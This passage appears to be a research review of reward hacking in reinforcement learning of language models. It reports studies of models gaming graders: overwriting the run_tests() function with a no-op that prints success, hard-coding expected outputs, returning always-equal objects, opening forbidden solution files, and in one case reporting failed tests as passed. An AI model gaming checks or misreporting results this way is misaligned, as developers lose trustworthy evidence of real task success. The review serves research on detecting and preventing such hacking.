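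Prime Intellect's explanation is that each rollout carries little information, and a visible reward that can still improve uses up most of it. Adding the rewards together does not by itself make them compete, because the expected gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the push towards the word does not depend on the visible score. The competition could come from an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the whole update, so a strong visible gradient leaves a smaller share for the word. Texts with "silver" may also have broken the rules more often.

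Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, confirm only half of the pattern. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with another language model as the only judge. Such judges sometimes accept a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Before this training, they fine-tuned the model on 2,000 examples, about a quarter of them fake answers of this kind, to make the exploits common enough to study. The exploits took hold in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 runs on easy ones.

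The two exploits affect reward differently, which probably explains the disagreement over easy tasks. A secret word adds to the reward of a text that already follows the rules, so it still raises the reward when the task is solved. A bracket replaces a real answer and can get at most the same passing reward. On the easy problems, the judge accepted 61 to 67 per cent of all answers early in training, so an accepted bracket scored only a little above the average answer. On the hard problems it accepted 19 to 23 per cent, and an accepted bracket had about 2.6 times the advantage it had on the easy ones. A lookup table in the median exercise also replaces a real answer, so Lyu and colleagues' result is the better guide to such exploits.

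### Two attempts to block the word

Prime Intellect also added a rule that no word could contain the letter v. Every text with "silver" breaks this rule, yet the company reports that the word spread through the model's outputs more readily than before. It explains that many ordinary words contain a v, so the visible score stopped improving early and the model could then gain only from the hidden reward.

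The rule was also a weak deterrent if the visible score was an average. If the rule were one of ten equal checks, breaking it would lower a text's reward by (1 − w)/10, while including "silver" would add w. The word would therefore raise the total reward whenever w exceeded 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A text that had already broken the rule by using "have" or "every" would lose nothing more by adding "silver".

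The other attempt was an instruction not to write about metals or metallic colours. With it, the model adopted "silver" in 41 steps, compared with 64 with no such message. A message that allowed the model to "optimize for any scoring patterns" gave 51 steps. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely despite the "not", which would in effect raise the word's base rate. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the word again took over fastest under the ban, in 53 steps compared with 66 with no message, but it did not take over within 100 steps under the permissive message.

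These are small models, which may handle a negative instruction worse than larger ones do. The run with no message took 64 steps, and the earlier run that averaged all the rules took 58. If their settings were the same, identical runs can differ by at least six steps, so a difference of that size between other runs could be chance.

### Is there a rarity floor?

Prime Intellect concludes that there is "no rarity floor" and that any behaviour with a nonzero probability will eventually be amplified. The experiment supports a much narrower claim. Taken literally, the conclusion applies to every possible text, because a softmax policy gives each one some probability.

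At a base rate of 0.16 per cent, Tuesday appears in 18 per cent of batches of 128, or about once every five steps, and has a 98 per cent chance of appearing at least once in the first 20 steps. The model therefore had early examples to learn from, and the run mainly measured how fast a word spreads once it has been sampled. A word a thousand times rarer would take 5,000 steps on average to appear once, and would have a 2 per cent chance of appearing in a run of 100 steps. The study provides no evidence about behaviours that rare, although at $0.64 per 100 steps, running 5,000 steps would cost only about $32.

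Lyu and colleagues did test exploits at their natural rates. Before fine-tuning, their model produced one of the 14 known kinds of fake answer 19 times in 174,760 attempts. At 256 answers per step, that is about one every 36 steps, and the judge would reject some of those. In three control runs without planted examples, no exploit took hold within 300 steps.

They also measured how the delay depends on rarity, counting an exploit as established once its share of test answers had risen by five percentage points. The number of steps this took was roughly inversely proportional to the number of rewarded exploits per step at the start, as the plain gradient predicts. In the main runs, no exploit became established if it started with fewer than 1.92 rewarded instances per step. If their fitted line held far outside the range they tested, exploits starting at their natural rates would take more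 than 10,000 steps to become established, even with a judge that accepted every fake answer.

Tuesday started at about 0.2 rewarded texts per step and still reached nearly half of all texts in 100 steps, so 1.92 is not a general floor. One likely reason is the learning rate, which was 10⁻⁴ for the keyword runs and 10⁻⁶ for the mathematics runs. The two rates are not directly comparable, since Prime Intellect's *What is Lab?* describes a service that trains a small set of added parameters (LoRA), which usually calls for a higher rate. Any practical floor depends on the learning rate, the number of rollouts and the length of the run.

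In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted rewards in a somewhat larger model, Qwen3-4B. They added a bonus of 0.5 for certain words or styles to a judge's quality score. The model adopted the rewarded words at step 116 on instruction-following tasks and at step 91 on health questions. It never adopted two of the eight rewarded behaviours, a warm tone in the instruction-following tasks and a fixed format in the health answers. The researchers suspect that both behaviours were too rare there, and that the model might have adopted them in a longer run.

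In these experiments, bonuses took hold sooner not only when the rewarded behaviour was more common, but also when it tended to accompany good answers, which training was reinforcing anyway. Early in training, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in poor ones, and its bonus took 478 steps to take hold in one task and 460 in the other.

An exploit that was not planted can be so rare that a model never learns it during a training run. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to exploit a flawed reward during reinforcement learning.

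Direct sampling measures very low base rates poorly, so the research group EleutherAI is testing a shortcut. The group writes the first few words of an exploit's reasoning into the model's answer, lets the model continue, and counts how often the exploit follows. Multiplying that fraction by the probability that the model would write those first words itself gives an estimate of the base rate. If that probability is one in 100,000 and the exploit follows a fifth of the time, the estimate is two exploits per million answers. Direct sampling would need about 500,000 answers to find one. The estimate leaves out exploits that begin in other ways.

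## Overwriting the tests in coding tasks

Prime Intellect deliberately added a reward for its secret word, but developers who train models on code can create a loophole by accident. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) built a benchmark around one such mistake. They did not tell the model about the loophole or train it on examples, so any growth in its use came from reinforcement learning.

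### The loophole

The model, Qwen3-4B, writes Python programs for medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Each prompt mentions that the function run_tests() will evaluate the answer. The real run_tests() contains a list of checks and stops with an error if one fails. An answer passes if the function finishes without an error.

In Python, a second function with the same name replaces the first. If a developer makes the mistake of loading the tests before the model's code, an answer can define its own run_tests(), and the grader will call that one and skip the real checks. For example, in the problem of finding the median of two sorted lists, an answer could return 0 for every input, add a run_tests() that does nothing, and pass.

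Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) extended the benchmark in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They gave 3.0 points for passing and 0.5 for compiling, which leads to five possible outcomes for a program that compiles.

| Outcome | Solves the problem | Defines run_tests() | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | No | 3.5 |
| Correct with overwrite | Yes | Yes | 3.5 |
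| Hack | No | Yes, and passes it | 3.5 |
| Failed overwrite | No | Yes, but fails it | 0.5 |
| Wrong | No | No | 0.5 |

### Early hits

Before training, Qwen3-4B replaced the tests or tried to in 0.09 per cent of its answers, according to *Steering RL Training*. GRPO then trained it for 200 steps, with 16 answers per prompt and a total batch size of 256. If 256 counted prompts, each step would have 4,096 answers. The 2026 paper makes clear that it counts rollouts, 16 prompts with 16 answers each. The expected number of early hits is therefore

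256 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.23 per step

or about one every four steps. At that rate, a run has a 90 per cent chance of sampling the behaviour within ten steps. Rewarded hits come somewhat less often, because the 0.09 per cent includes failed overwrites.

The base rate is uncertain. The test set had 113 problems with 10 answers each, so the figure of 0.09 per cent may come from a single answer out of 1,130. In that case, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.49 per cent, which would mean anything from one hit in about 175 steps to more than one per step.

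In every run, hacks outnumbered correct answers after 80 to 100 steps. If the first hack appeared within about ten steps, most of this time went into making hacks more common rather than finding them.

The training set had 992 problems, so at 16 per step a full pass took 62 steps. By the time hacks outnumbered correct answers, the model had trained on each problem only once or twice. Nearly all the growth in hacking on any one problem must therefore have come from training on the others.

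### What the model learned

*Steering RL Training* tested the trained models on new problems and changed the function's name, for example to verify_answer. About 79 per cent of the answers were hacks. In another 14 per cent, the model solved the problem but overwrote the tests anyway, so it overwrote them in about 93 per cent of answers. Models trained without the loophole hacked in close to 0 per cent of answers.

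Some of the replacement tests did nothing, while others checked only the easy examples from the prompt or treated the program's wrong results as correct. Others printed the results without checking them, which a programmer might also do to demonstrate a function.

Wong, Engels and Nanda take the low base rate as evidence that the model was not merely confused about its instructions. The low rate does show that training made the behaviour common, but not what the model thought run_tests() was for. In one run, the prompt explained that the function checks test cases and raises an error if any fail. That model ended at about 21 per cent, so confusion may explain part of the 79 per cent, though a single run is weak evidence. The update rewards an overwrite equally whether or not the model understands what it does.

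Late in some runs, the model stopped solving problems that it had earlier solved while also overwriting the tests. A correct answer that overwrites the tests earns 3.5, the same as a hack. Once nearly every answer overwrites the tests, solving the problem brings no extra reward, so training no longer maintains the skill.

### Discarding hacks and penalizing them

*Steering RL Training* compared two remedies, using a detector that identified hacks with perfect accuracy. Screening removes every hack before GRPO calculates the advantages, so hacks don't affect the policy gradient. A penalty keeps the hacks in the batch but removes the reward for passing, so a hack scores no higher than a wrong answer.

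With the penalty, the trained models hacked about as rarely as the original model, close to 0 per cent. With screening, the rate rose slowly to 0.9 per cent, even though no hack had earned credit. Each figure comes from only three runs. When Wong and colleagues repeated the screening experiment with ten runs of 400 steps each, hacking broke out in four, so the first experiment had understated the problem.

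Hacks share most of their text with answers that the detector lets through. The benchmark doesn't count a correct answer as a hack even if it overwrites the tests, so the answer stays in the batch and earns full reward. GRPO gives the same credit to every token in an answer, including those that define run_tests(). The model therefore becomes more likely to define run_tests() on every problem, including those it can't solve, where doing so produces a hack.

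Suppose a group of 16 answers contains 3 correct answers, 4 hacks and 9 wrong answers, and one of the correct answers also overwrites run_tests(). Screening removes the 4 hacks. Of the 12 answers left, 3 pass, and each of those gets an advantage of √(9/3), or +1.73. No other remaining answer defines run_tests(), so training favours overwriting it.

With the penalty, all 16 answers count. The 3 correct ones get an advantage of +2.08 each, and the other 13 get −0.48. The advantages of the five answers that define run_tests() add up to only +0.16, and one more hack in place of a wrong answer would make the total negative. The penalty discourages defining run_tests() as hacks become more common, while screening discards the answers that would count against it.

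In one run that Wong and colleagues examined closely, most of what remained after screening was either failed overwrites or correct answers that also overwrote the tests. Failed overwrites get no more reward than wrong answers, so they probably became more common because they resemble the overwrites that are rewarded. Screening might work better if it removed every answer that touches the tests, including correct ones. Wong and colleagues partly do this by making the detector more sensitive when they combine it with screening.

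A penalty can fail too if the detector misses some hacks. If it misses one in ten, the average hack earns

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

This is more than the 0.5 for a wrong answer, so hacking still earns more reward on a problem that the model almost never solves. Hacking took over in one run of *Steering RL Training* in which a random tenth of the detector's labels were wrong. A penalty of 4.0 instead of 3.0 would lower the average reward for a hack to −0.1. But an imperfect detector also flags some honest answers, and a larger penalty would reduce their reward further.

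### Easier problems and partial credit

Wong and colleagues also trained models on easier sets of 992 problems. Without any detector, the model hacked in all ten runs on the standard set, where it initially solved 20 per cent of problems. On the easiest set, where it initially solved 49 per cent, it hacked in six of ten runs, and the hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps changed almost nothing, so the runs without hacking were not simply slower to develop it.

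The likely reason is that an early hack gets a smaller advantage when more answers in its group pass, as with the fake mathematics answers that Lyu and colleagues studied. The advantage is 2.0 if 20 per cent of the group passes, but about 1.0 if 49 per cent does. Correct answers also become more common as training continues, which lowers the advantage further.

Partial credit had a weaker effect. When Wong and colleagues rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed, the first hack appeared no later than before, because partial credit did not hide the exploit. The time from the first hack to the breakout increased slightly, because the first 50 hacks received a smaller average advantage and hacking grew more slowly. The overall delay was not statistically significant.

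### A simulator for the onset of hacking

Deng and colleagues studied how well developers can predict when an exploit will take over, using 325 training runs on LeetCode problems with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The runs produced more than 19.3 million rollouts and took about 9,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. In 305 runs, the loophole was the replaceable run_tests() function. The other 20, called the Lazy suite, let a program pass if it gave the right results for the few examples printed in the prompt.

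Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. They define a hack more broadly than Wong and colleagues do, counting failed overwrites that would weaken the tests and correct programs with a weakened test function. Their onset therefore marks when overwriting becomes common, even on problems the model can still solve.

Their simulator, SimHack, does not contain a language model. For each prompt it stores three probabilities, which say how often an answer is correct, a hack or something else. It then alternates between two operations:

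1. Sample. Take the prompts scheduled for this step and draw the outcomes of, say, 16 answers to each from its three probabilities.
2. Update. Compare each outcome's reward with the average for its prompt, as GRPO does, and use the results to adjust the probabilities for every prompt, including those not in the batch.

In simplified form, the update is

new S ∝ α · S + β

where S is the table of probabilities, and α and β depend on what the simulator has just sampled. The α term makes a behaviour more or less common in proportion to how common it already is. The β term adds to a behaviour regardless of its current probability, and it is how a rewarded hack on one prompt raises hacking on others.

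To calculate β, SimHack gives each prompt two lists of numbers, one for how it influences other prompts and one for how it responds to them. When one prompt's influence list closely matches another's response list, a rewarded hack on the first has a large effect on the second. SimHack learns these lists from real training runs. In practice, it adds the update to the logarithm of the odds, which multiplies the odds themselves.

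For example, suppose a model hacks prompt A in 1 per cent of its answers and prompt B in one answer in 100,000. With 16 answers per visit, training on B alone would need about 6,000 visits to find one hack. If each update that rewards a hack on A also multiplies the odds on B by 1.1, 70 such updates raise the rate on B to about 0.8 per cent, even if no hack on B has been sampled. The growth equation for two behaviours treats all prompts as one, so it has no term for the effect of hacks on one prompt on the hack rate of another.

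Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model with one training recipe, then used it to predict the outcomes of eight recipes for the larger model. A recipe includes the starting model, the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of answers per prompt. Before simulating a recipe, they sampled the untrained model about a thousand times on each prompt to estimate its starting probabilities.

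SimHack's predicted median onset was off by 11.3 per cent on average. When five real runs of the same recipe were used to predict the median of another five, the average error was 23.5 per cent. Onset therefore varies a good deal by chance, and comparing two recipes with one run each can easily put them in the wrong order. SimHack's average looks slightly better than it should, because both methods have an error of exactly zero for the recipe with the lowest learning rate. Probably no run of that recipe reached onset, in which case Deng and colleagues count the last step as the onset. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9 per cent for SimHack and 26.9 per cent for the real runs.

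### What brings the onset forward

Sampling more answers per prompt led to an earlier onset of hacking. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack. But they kept the number of prompts per step fixed, so going from 16 to 64 answers also quadrupled the total number of rollouts. A lone success also gets more credit in a larger group, by the √(G − 1) rule. Since the first hacks appeared early even with 16 answers, faster growth may have mattered as much as earlier discovery.

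Starting with the easiest problems also made hacking begin earlier. Wong and colleagues found that easier problems delay hacking, but they replaced hard problems with easier ones, whereas Deng and colleagues kept the same problems and changed only their order. The hard problems therefore arrived together later on, in batches where few correct answers compete with a hack for credit. Deng and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the earlier hacking but do not test it separately.

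To look for safer orders, they then designed several by hand, simulated them with SimHack, and chose four to try in real training. They compared these with a random order and with orders that put the easiest problems first, the most often hacked problems first, or the most often hacked problems last. On average, the four chosen orders delayed onset by 96.6 per cent, so the model trained for almost twice as many steps before hacks made up half of its answers. Before onset, the share of correct answers without a hack was 4.7 per cent higher in relative terms.

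The loophole was still there, and the benefit is a delay in hacking. This helps developers who stop training when hacking starts to rise, because they get more useful training first. If they train for a long, fixed period instead, the model may still learn the same exploit.

### A rare exploit that beat a common one

In the Lazy suite, a program that passed the printed examples without solving the problem was either a real attempt with a mistake the examples did not reveal, or a program that hard-coded the expected results, like the lookup table in the median exercise. Before training, mistaken attempts were fairly common and hard-coding was much rarer, yet hard-coding eventually dominated.

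Generalization between prompts may explain this. Mistaken programs are wrong in different ways, as in the study of leaky coding tests, so rewarding one does little to make others more likely. Hard-coding is the same trick on every problem, so rewarding it on one prompt makes it more likely on all the others. It also passes the examples every time, whereas a mistaken program passes them only by luck.

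Deng and colleagues used β to rank the Lazy prompts by how strongly hacking on them spreads to other prompts. One of the top three asks for the number of ways to colour a grid. The sampled answer returned fixed numbers for three grid sizes, including 580,986 for a five-by-five grid, and 0 for everything else. Developers could inspect or remove highly ranked prompts before training. But the instructions in this suite ask for the "most minimalist" code and tell the model to pass the examples shown, which may encourage hard-coding more than an ordinary coding task would.

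### Does the base rate predict the onset?

In Prime Intellect's keyword experiment, rarer words generally took longer to spread. This is compatible with Deng and colleagues' finding that a model with a higher rate of hacking before training can take longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate.

The keyword comparison held almost everything else constant and used only one prompt, so the exploit had no other prompts to spread to. In coding tasks, the hack rate is an average over hundreds of prompts, and how the hacks are distributed among them matters. Two models can both hack in 0.1 per cent of answers, but if one model's hacks come from a few prompts that influence all the others and the other model's are isolated oddities, the first is likely to reach onset much sooner.

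The number of correct answers also matters, because each hack receives less credit when the model solves more problems, even if it also hacks more often. The base rate still determines how long it takes to sample the first hack, but at the rates in these experiments that takes only a few steps, and the rest of the recipe has more influence on the onset of hacking.

### Exploits that hardly spread

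EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a coding testbed, djinn, in which exploits proved hard to elicit. Djinn has about 750 problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own flawed grader, and a secure grader checks whether the program really works. In the simplest cases, a program passes if it contains a particular comment. In a harder case, the grader calculates the expected results after running the program, so the program can change the inputs to ones for which it already has the correct results. Hints in the prompt, disguised as log entries or specifications, make it possible to work out the flaw.

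EleutherAI trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters using several versions of reinforcement learning, including some that gave the model feedback and a second attempt. The models learned to use exploits very slowly or not at all unless they were prompted to look for them. In one run, the gap between the flawed graders' rewards and the secure grader's grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Some of that gap came from genuine attempts at the task that had bugs the weak tests missed.

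EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When told to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35 per cent of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25 per cent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 per cent. EleutherAI suspects that in Qwen models, a tendency to hack does not readily generalize from one coding problem to another.

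That cannot be true of every exploit, since the smaller Qwen3-4B applied the run_tests() trick to hundreds of problems. The testbeds differ in how much a model has to generalise. A replaced run_tests() works on every problem in Wong and colleagues' benchmark. In djinn, an average exploit works on one problem in 26, so a batch of 16 prompts would usually contain at most one problem where it works. Learning to insert a magic comment also does not teach a model to alter a grader's inputs. In SimHack's terms, β would be large between prompts with the same flaw and small between prompts with different flaws. A model could compensate by learning to look for flaws in general, which GPT-OSS seems to do more easily than Qwen.

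### Estimating rates too low to measure

EleutherAI then turned to GPT-OSS-20B to test its shortcut for estimating low base rates, which starts the model's reasoning with a few words that might lead to an exploit. The shortcut works best with words that the model might have written itself. To get them, EleutherAI fine-tunes a copy of the model on exploit code without any reasoning, then lets the copy reason before it answers. The first words of the copy's reasoning become an opening for the original model to continue. The estimate is

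average of E · p(y) / q(y)

where y is an opening, p(y) is the probability that the original model would write it, q(y) is the probability that the copy would, and E is 1 if an exploit follows and 0 if not. Dividing by q(y) corrects for the copy's preference for such openings. This method is called importance sampling, and with enough samples it gives the right answer on average.

EleutherAI trained the model on other kinds of exploit and compared the estimates with direct counts at several checkpoints.

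| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

At the first checkpoint, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low. With 256 rollouts per step, it implies one exploit every 1.3 million steps, while the measured rate implies one every 13 or 14. A developer relying on the estimate would conclude that training would never find the exploit, when it would actually appear several times in the first hundred steps. Later estimates were much closer, but by then ordinary sampling could find the exploits easily. Some of these estimates exceeded 100 per cent, because a few openings with a large p/q ratio can dominate the average.

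The early estimates failed because they were based on searches for deliberate exploits. At checkpoint 15, the reasoning behind 62.5 per cent of successful exploits contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". The model had reasoned normally and happened to write code that the grader wrongly accepted. By checkpoint 44, this share had fallen to 16.7 per cent. Qwen3-4B's first overwrites may have been similar accidents, since a run_tests() that prints a few results looks like ordinary demonstration code. An exploit can therefore first appear by accident and become deliberate only after it has been rewarded.

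The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. From the first few checkpoints, it perfectly separated six cases in which an exploit later passed 10 per cent from ten in which it did not. But eight of those ten came from models that had not trained on exploits, which made them easy to tell apart. EleutherAI also used supervised fine-tuning throughout, so it is unknown whether the trend would work as well during reinforcement learning.

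## When honest solutions are scarce: failed cheating, retreat and return

EleutherAI's estimates concern exploits that are almost too rare to sample. A model can also try an exploit constantly and gain nothing because the attempts fail. *When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026) describes two small models that at first kept trying to rewrite their tests without success. They stopped and went back to solving the problems, then later returned to rewriting the tests in a way that passed.

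Wu and Tang used GRPO to train Phi-4-mini-instruct, which has about 4 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 200 steps on medium and hard LeetCode problems. Both models date from late 2024, before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became a standard part of training, so any hacking would come from the experiment itself. The batch size, the rewards (0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing) and the replaceable run_tests() function matched those in Wong and colleagues' benchmark. Nothing in the prompt encouraged the models to replace the function.

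### Three phases

| Steps | Typical behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Many answers replace the tests with checks of their own | Most fail those checks and earn 0.5 |
| 10 to 25 | Most answers are honest attempts | Few are correct |
| From about 25 | Answers replace the tests with a printed success message | They earn 3.5 and soon dominate |

Wu and Tang found this pattern in both models with five random seeds. Their settings may explain part of the timing, since the learning rate was still rising during the first ten steps and the policy could not change much in that time.

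At step 5, for example, Phi had to write a function that determines whether two strings are exactly one edit apart. It added its own run_tests(), which included an incorrect check that "abc" and "abdc" are not one edit apart, although inserting a single letter turns the first into the second. The check failed, and the answer earned only the 0.5 for compiling. Even a correct program can lose its reward this way. At step 100, on another problem, Phi's run_tests() only printed that all tests had passed, and the answer earned 3.5.

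### Why frequent attempts were not enough

The exploit works only if the answer defines run_tests() and the new function contains nothing that can fail. The models often defined the function from the first step, but seldom wrote one that could not fail. The discovery formula applies to both conditions together, so the overall rate of rewriting is a poor predictor of how soon a rewrite that earns reward will appear in training.

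A failed rewrite earns the same reward as a wrong answer, so GRPO has no signal in a group where nothing passes and every program compiles. If one honest answer passes, the failed rewrites get a negative advantage. Because all rewrites begin with the same line of code, penalizing the failed ones also makes successful rewrites less likely.

Suppose that a share f of rewrites pass and a share h of honest attempts pass. If all the programs compile, the average rewards are

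rewrite: 0.5 + 3f
honest attempt: 0.5 + 3h

Rewriting the tests gets more reward on average than honest attempts once f is greater than h. Suppose 40 per cent of answers rewrite the tests and 2 per cent of those pass, while 5 per cent of honest attempts pass. Training will discourage rewriting, but it will also favour successful rewrites over failed ones. After a while, perhaps only 10 per cent of answers rewrite the tests, but 10 per cent of those pass. Rewriting now gets more reward on average than honest attempts, although successful rewrites have only grown from 0.8 to 1 per cent of all answers.

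Wu and Tang suggest a different explanation for the return, that the honest attempts in the middle phase indirectly taught the models what a passing output looks like, which led to a better way of cheating. Their results don't distinguish this from the simpler account, in which one kind of rewrite dies out while another slowly spreads. Counting the print-only rewrites at each step would help, because under the simpler account their share of all rewrites should already have been rising during the retreat.

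The early rewrites may have come from habit rather than attempts to cheat. Programmers often add a few checks below a function, and Phi's checks at step 5 look like that habit. The pattern may also depend on how common the habit is before training. Qwen3-4B replaced the tests in only about one in a thousand answers before training, so it had no early wave of failed rewrites for training to reduce.

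### Changing the supply of honest rewards

If the models returned to rewriting because correct answers were scarce, training on easier problems should prevent this. Wu and Tang tested this by training on easy and medium problems instead of medium and hard ones. Phi kept solving problems honestly and never returned to rewriting, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still returned to it.

Easier problems also change what the model reads and writes, so Wu and Tang ran a more direct test in which they limited the number of correct answers that could contribute to each update to 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10 out of 256 rollouts. With lower caps, both models had a shorter honest phase and returned to cheating sooner. This is better causal evidence because the cap doesn't change the problems or the loophole.

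But the cap both reduces the immediate credit for honest answers and slows the model's progress at solving problems, which keeps later honest answers scarce. Each effect lowers either h or the reinforcement that comes with it. Wu and Tang also describe no matching limit on successful rewrites, so with a cap of 10, a step with 50 correct answers and 20 hacks would have reinforced twice as many hacks as correct answers.

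Correct answers don't have to be very rare for an exploit to spread. Wong and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B was solving about 35 per cent of its problems when hacking emerged. With the same rewards, honest attempts at that pass rate earn 1.55 on average, while a working hack earns 3.5. Prime Intellect's secret word spread even when the model had already mastered the visible task, so scarcity isn't always needed.

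### Larger models on hard tasks

Models may also cheat more within a single attempt when success is scarce, even without any training. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave five larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three puzzle games with a hidden solution file and a bug in the game's code. They raised the difficulty by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle and adding disks or shuffles in the other two games. For most combinations of model and game, cheating increased with difficulty. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning had little effect, though Claude and Gemini cheated less. Each model played each game only ten times at each difficulty, so the individual rates are rough.

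Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for an internal cause of cheating. They had models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, and used the difference in activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text) between the two kinds of story to measure "task badness". On coding tasks with contradictory tests, this measure rose in Qwen3.6-27B over the ten turns before the model cheated, and fell afterwards. Subtracting a moderate amount of this difference from the model's activations reduced cheating on one task from 97 to 39 per cent. Subtracting twice as much stopped the cheating, but the model then often reported failed tests as passed. In GPT-OSS-20B, the measure was just as high in runs that failed honestly, so it did not identify which runs would cheat.

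Neither experiment used policy-gradient updates, so neither directly tests Wu and Tang's explanation. But they suggest one way difficulty could affect training. If a model cheats more often when honest work fails, hard problems raise the exploit's base rate as well as the credit it gets.

### Advantage Modification

Wu and Tang also tried to use the models' activations to stop the return to hacking. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about subjects other than coding, with one sentence in each pair describing a shortcut and the other describing the same job done properly. They averaged the difference in activations over 60 pairs to get a "shortcut direction", which correctly sorted the 20 held-out pairs. They built similar directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated. The shortcut score closely tracked hacking during training, while the other two scores tracked it weakly or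 inconsistently.

Their method, *Advantage Modification*, uses this score to change the reward before GRPO calculates the advantages:

1. Measure how strongly each answer's activations point in the shortcut direction.
2. Express the result as z, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for the group.
3. If z is positive, multiply the reward by 1 − α · σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid function and α sets the strength.
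4. Calculate the advantages from the changed rewards.

(The paper says that the activations come from the last token of the prompt. All 16 answers share that prompt, so the score must actually depend on the answer.)

With α = 1, the reward for a hack one standard deviation above average (z = 1) falls from 3.5 points to about 0.94, still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. A hack earns less than 0.5 only if z exceeds 1.79. With α = 2, the multiplier is never above zero, and the hack at z = 1 earns −1.6. This probably explains why Phi's hack rate fell so sharply, from 84.0 per cent at α = 1 to 24.9 per cent at α = 2, and then levelled off.

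The table gives results on new problems with α = 2. The first number in each cell is the hack rate when the model could replace the tests, and the second is the share of problems it solved when it could not.

| Model | No intervention | AI judge penalty | Advantage Modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% / 1.2% | 31.6% / 8.1% | 24.9% / 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% / 1.9% | 23.6% / 4.3% | 15.1% / 5.1% |
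| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% / 11.5% | Not tested | 18.1% / 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% / 14.0% | Not tested | 16.0% / 24.5% |

When trained without the loophole, Phi solved 15.2 per cent of the problems and Llama 6.8 per cent, so the method recovered most of the lost coding ability. A version that subtracted a penalty instead of multiplying the reward did much worse, with hack rates of 64.8 per cent for Phi and 47.8 per cent for Llama. Removing the shortcut direction from the activations while the model wrote its answers did even worse.

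Since the score is relative to the group, some answers are above average even if none of them cheats. With α = 2, a correct answer among them loses its whole reward. This did surprisingly little harm when Wu and Tang used the method without a loophole, with Phi solving 15.0 per cent of problems and Llama 6.8 per cent. A bigger concern is that 15 to 25 per cent of answers were still hacks after 200 steps. Wu and Tang also chose α by comparing results on Phi, which may inflate that model's results.

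Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, got a stronger result with a similar penalty. Their Qwen3.5-9B model had to combine numbers to reach a target, and could cheat by opening a forbidden file that contained the target. It could also earn full reward honestly, because the prompt gave a range and the target was always the lowest number in that range. Ordinary GRPO nevertheless raised cheating from about 15 to 100 per cent within ten updates. With the penalty, cheating almost disappeared and the model solved 96 to 98 per cent of tasks honestly. A common exploit can therefore take over even when the model could learn to solve most tasks honestly.

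A policy might learn to evade the detector instead of giving up the exploit. Wong and colleagues saw this happen with penalties based on activations. Wu and Tang report that the shortcut direction barely changed during training, but they checked only models trained without the penalty, where training did not reward evading the detector.

### Learning what the grader accepts

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied when a model becomes able to recognise gaps in what its grader checks. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with a flawed grader that the model could fool in three ways. One was to return an object that evaluates as equal to anything. A second, complete set of tests, which did not affect the reward, measured whether the programs worked.

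At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each program solved the task, whether a limited grader would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the task. They call the ability these questions measure *proxy reward internalization*. Two other language models scored the replies. Scores on the first question passed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, on the second at step 47 and on the third at step 103. Hacking reached a sustained rate of 25 per cent only at about step 164.

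A combined score gave about 40 steps' warning of hacking. It also helped to distinguish between checkpoints with similarly low hack rates. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5 per cent of current answers were hacks, the hack rate 20 steps later averaged 37 per cent when the score was high and 5 per cent when it was low.

The order does not mean that the model understood the exploit before first using it. In an example from step 40, the model returned the object that equals anything and reasoned that this was a correct solution. By step 140, it wrote that the trick did not solve the problem but would pass. This matches EleutherAI's observation that exploits can begin as accidents and become deliberate later. Because the third question is an explicit request for a way to fool the grader, a good reply shows that the model can explain the flaw when asked, not that it was looking for one. The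 length of the warning also depends on the chosen thresholds.

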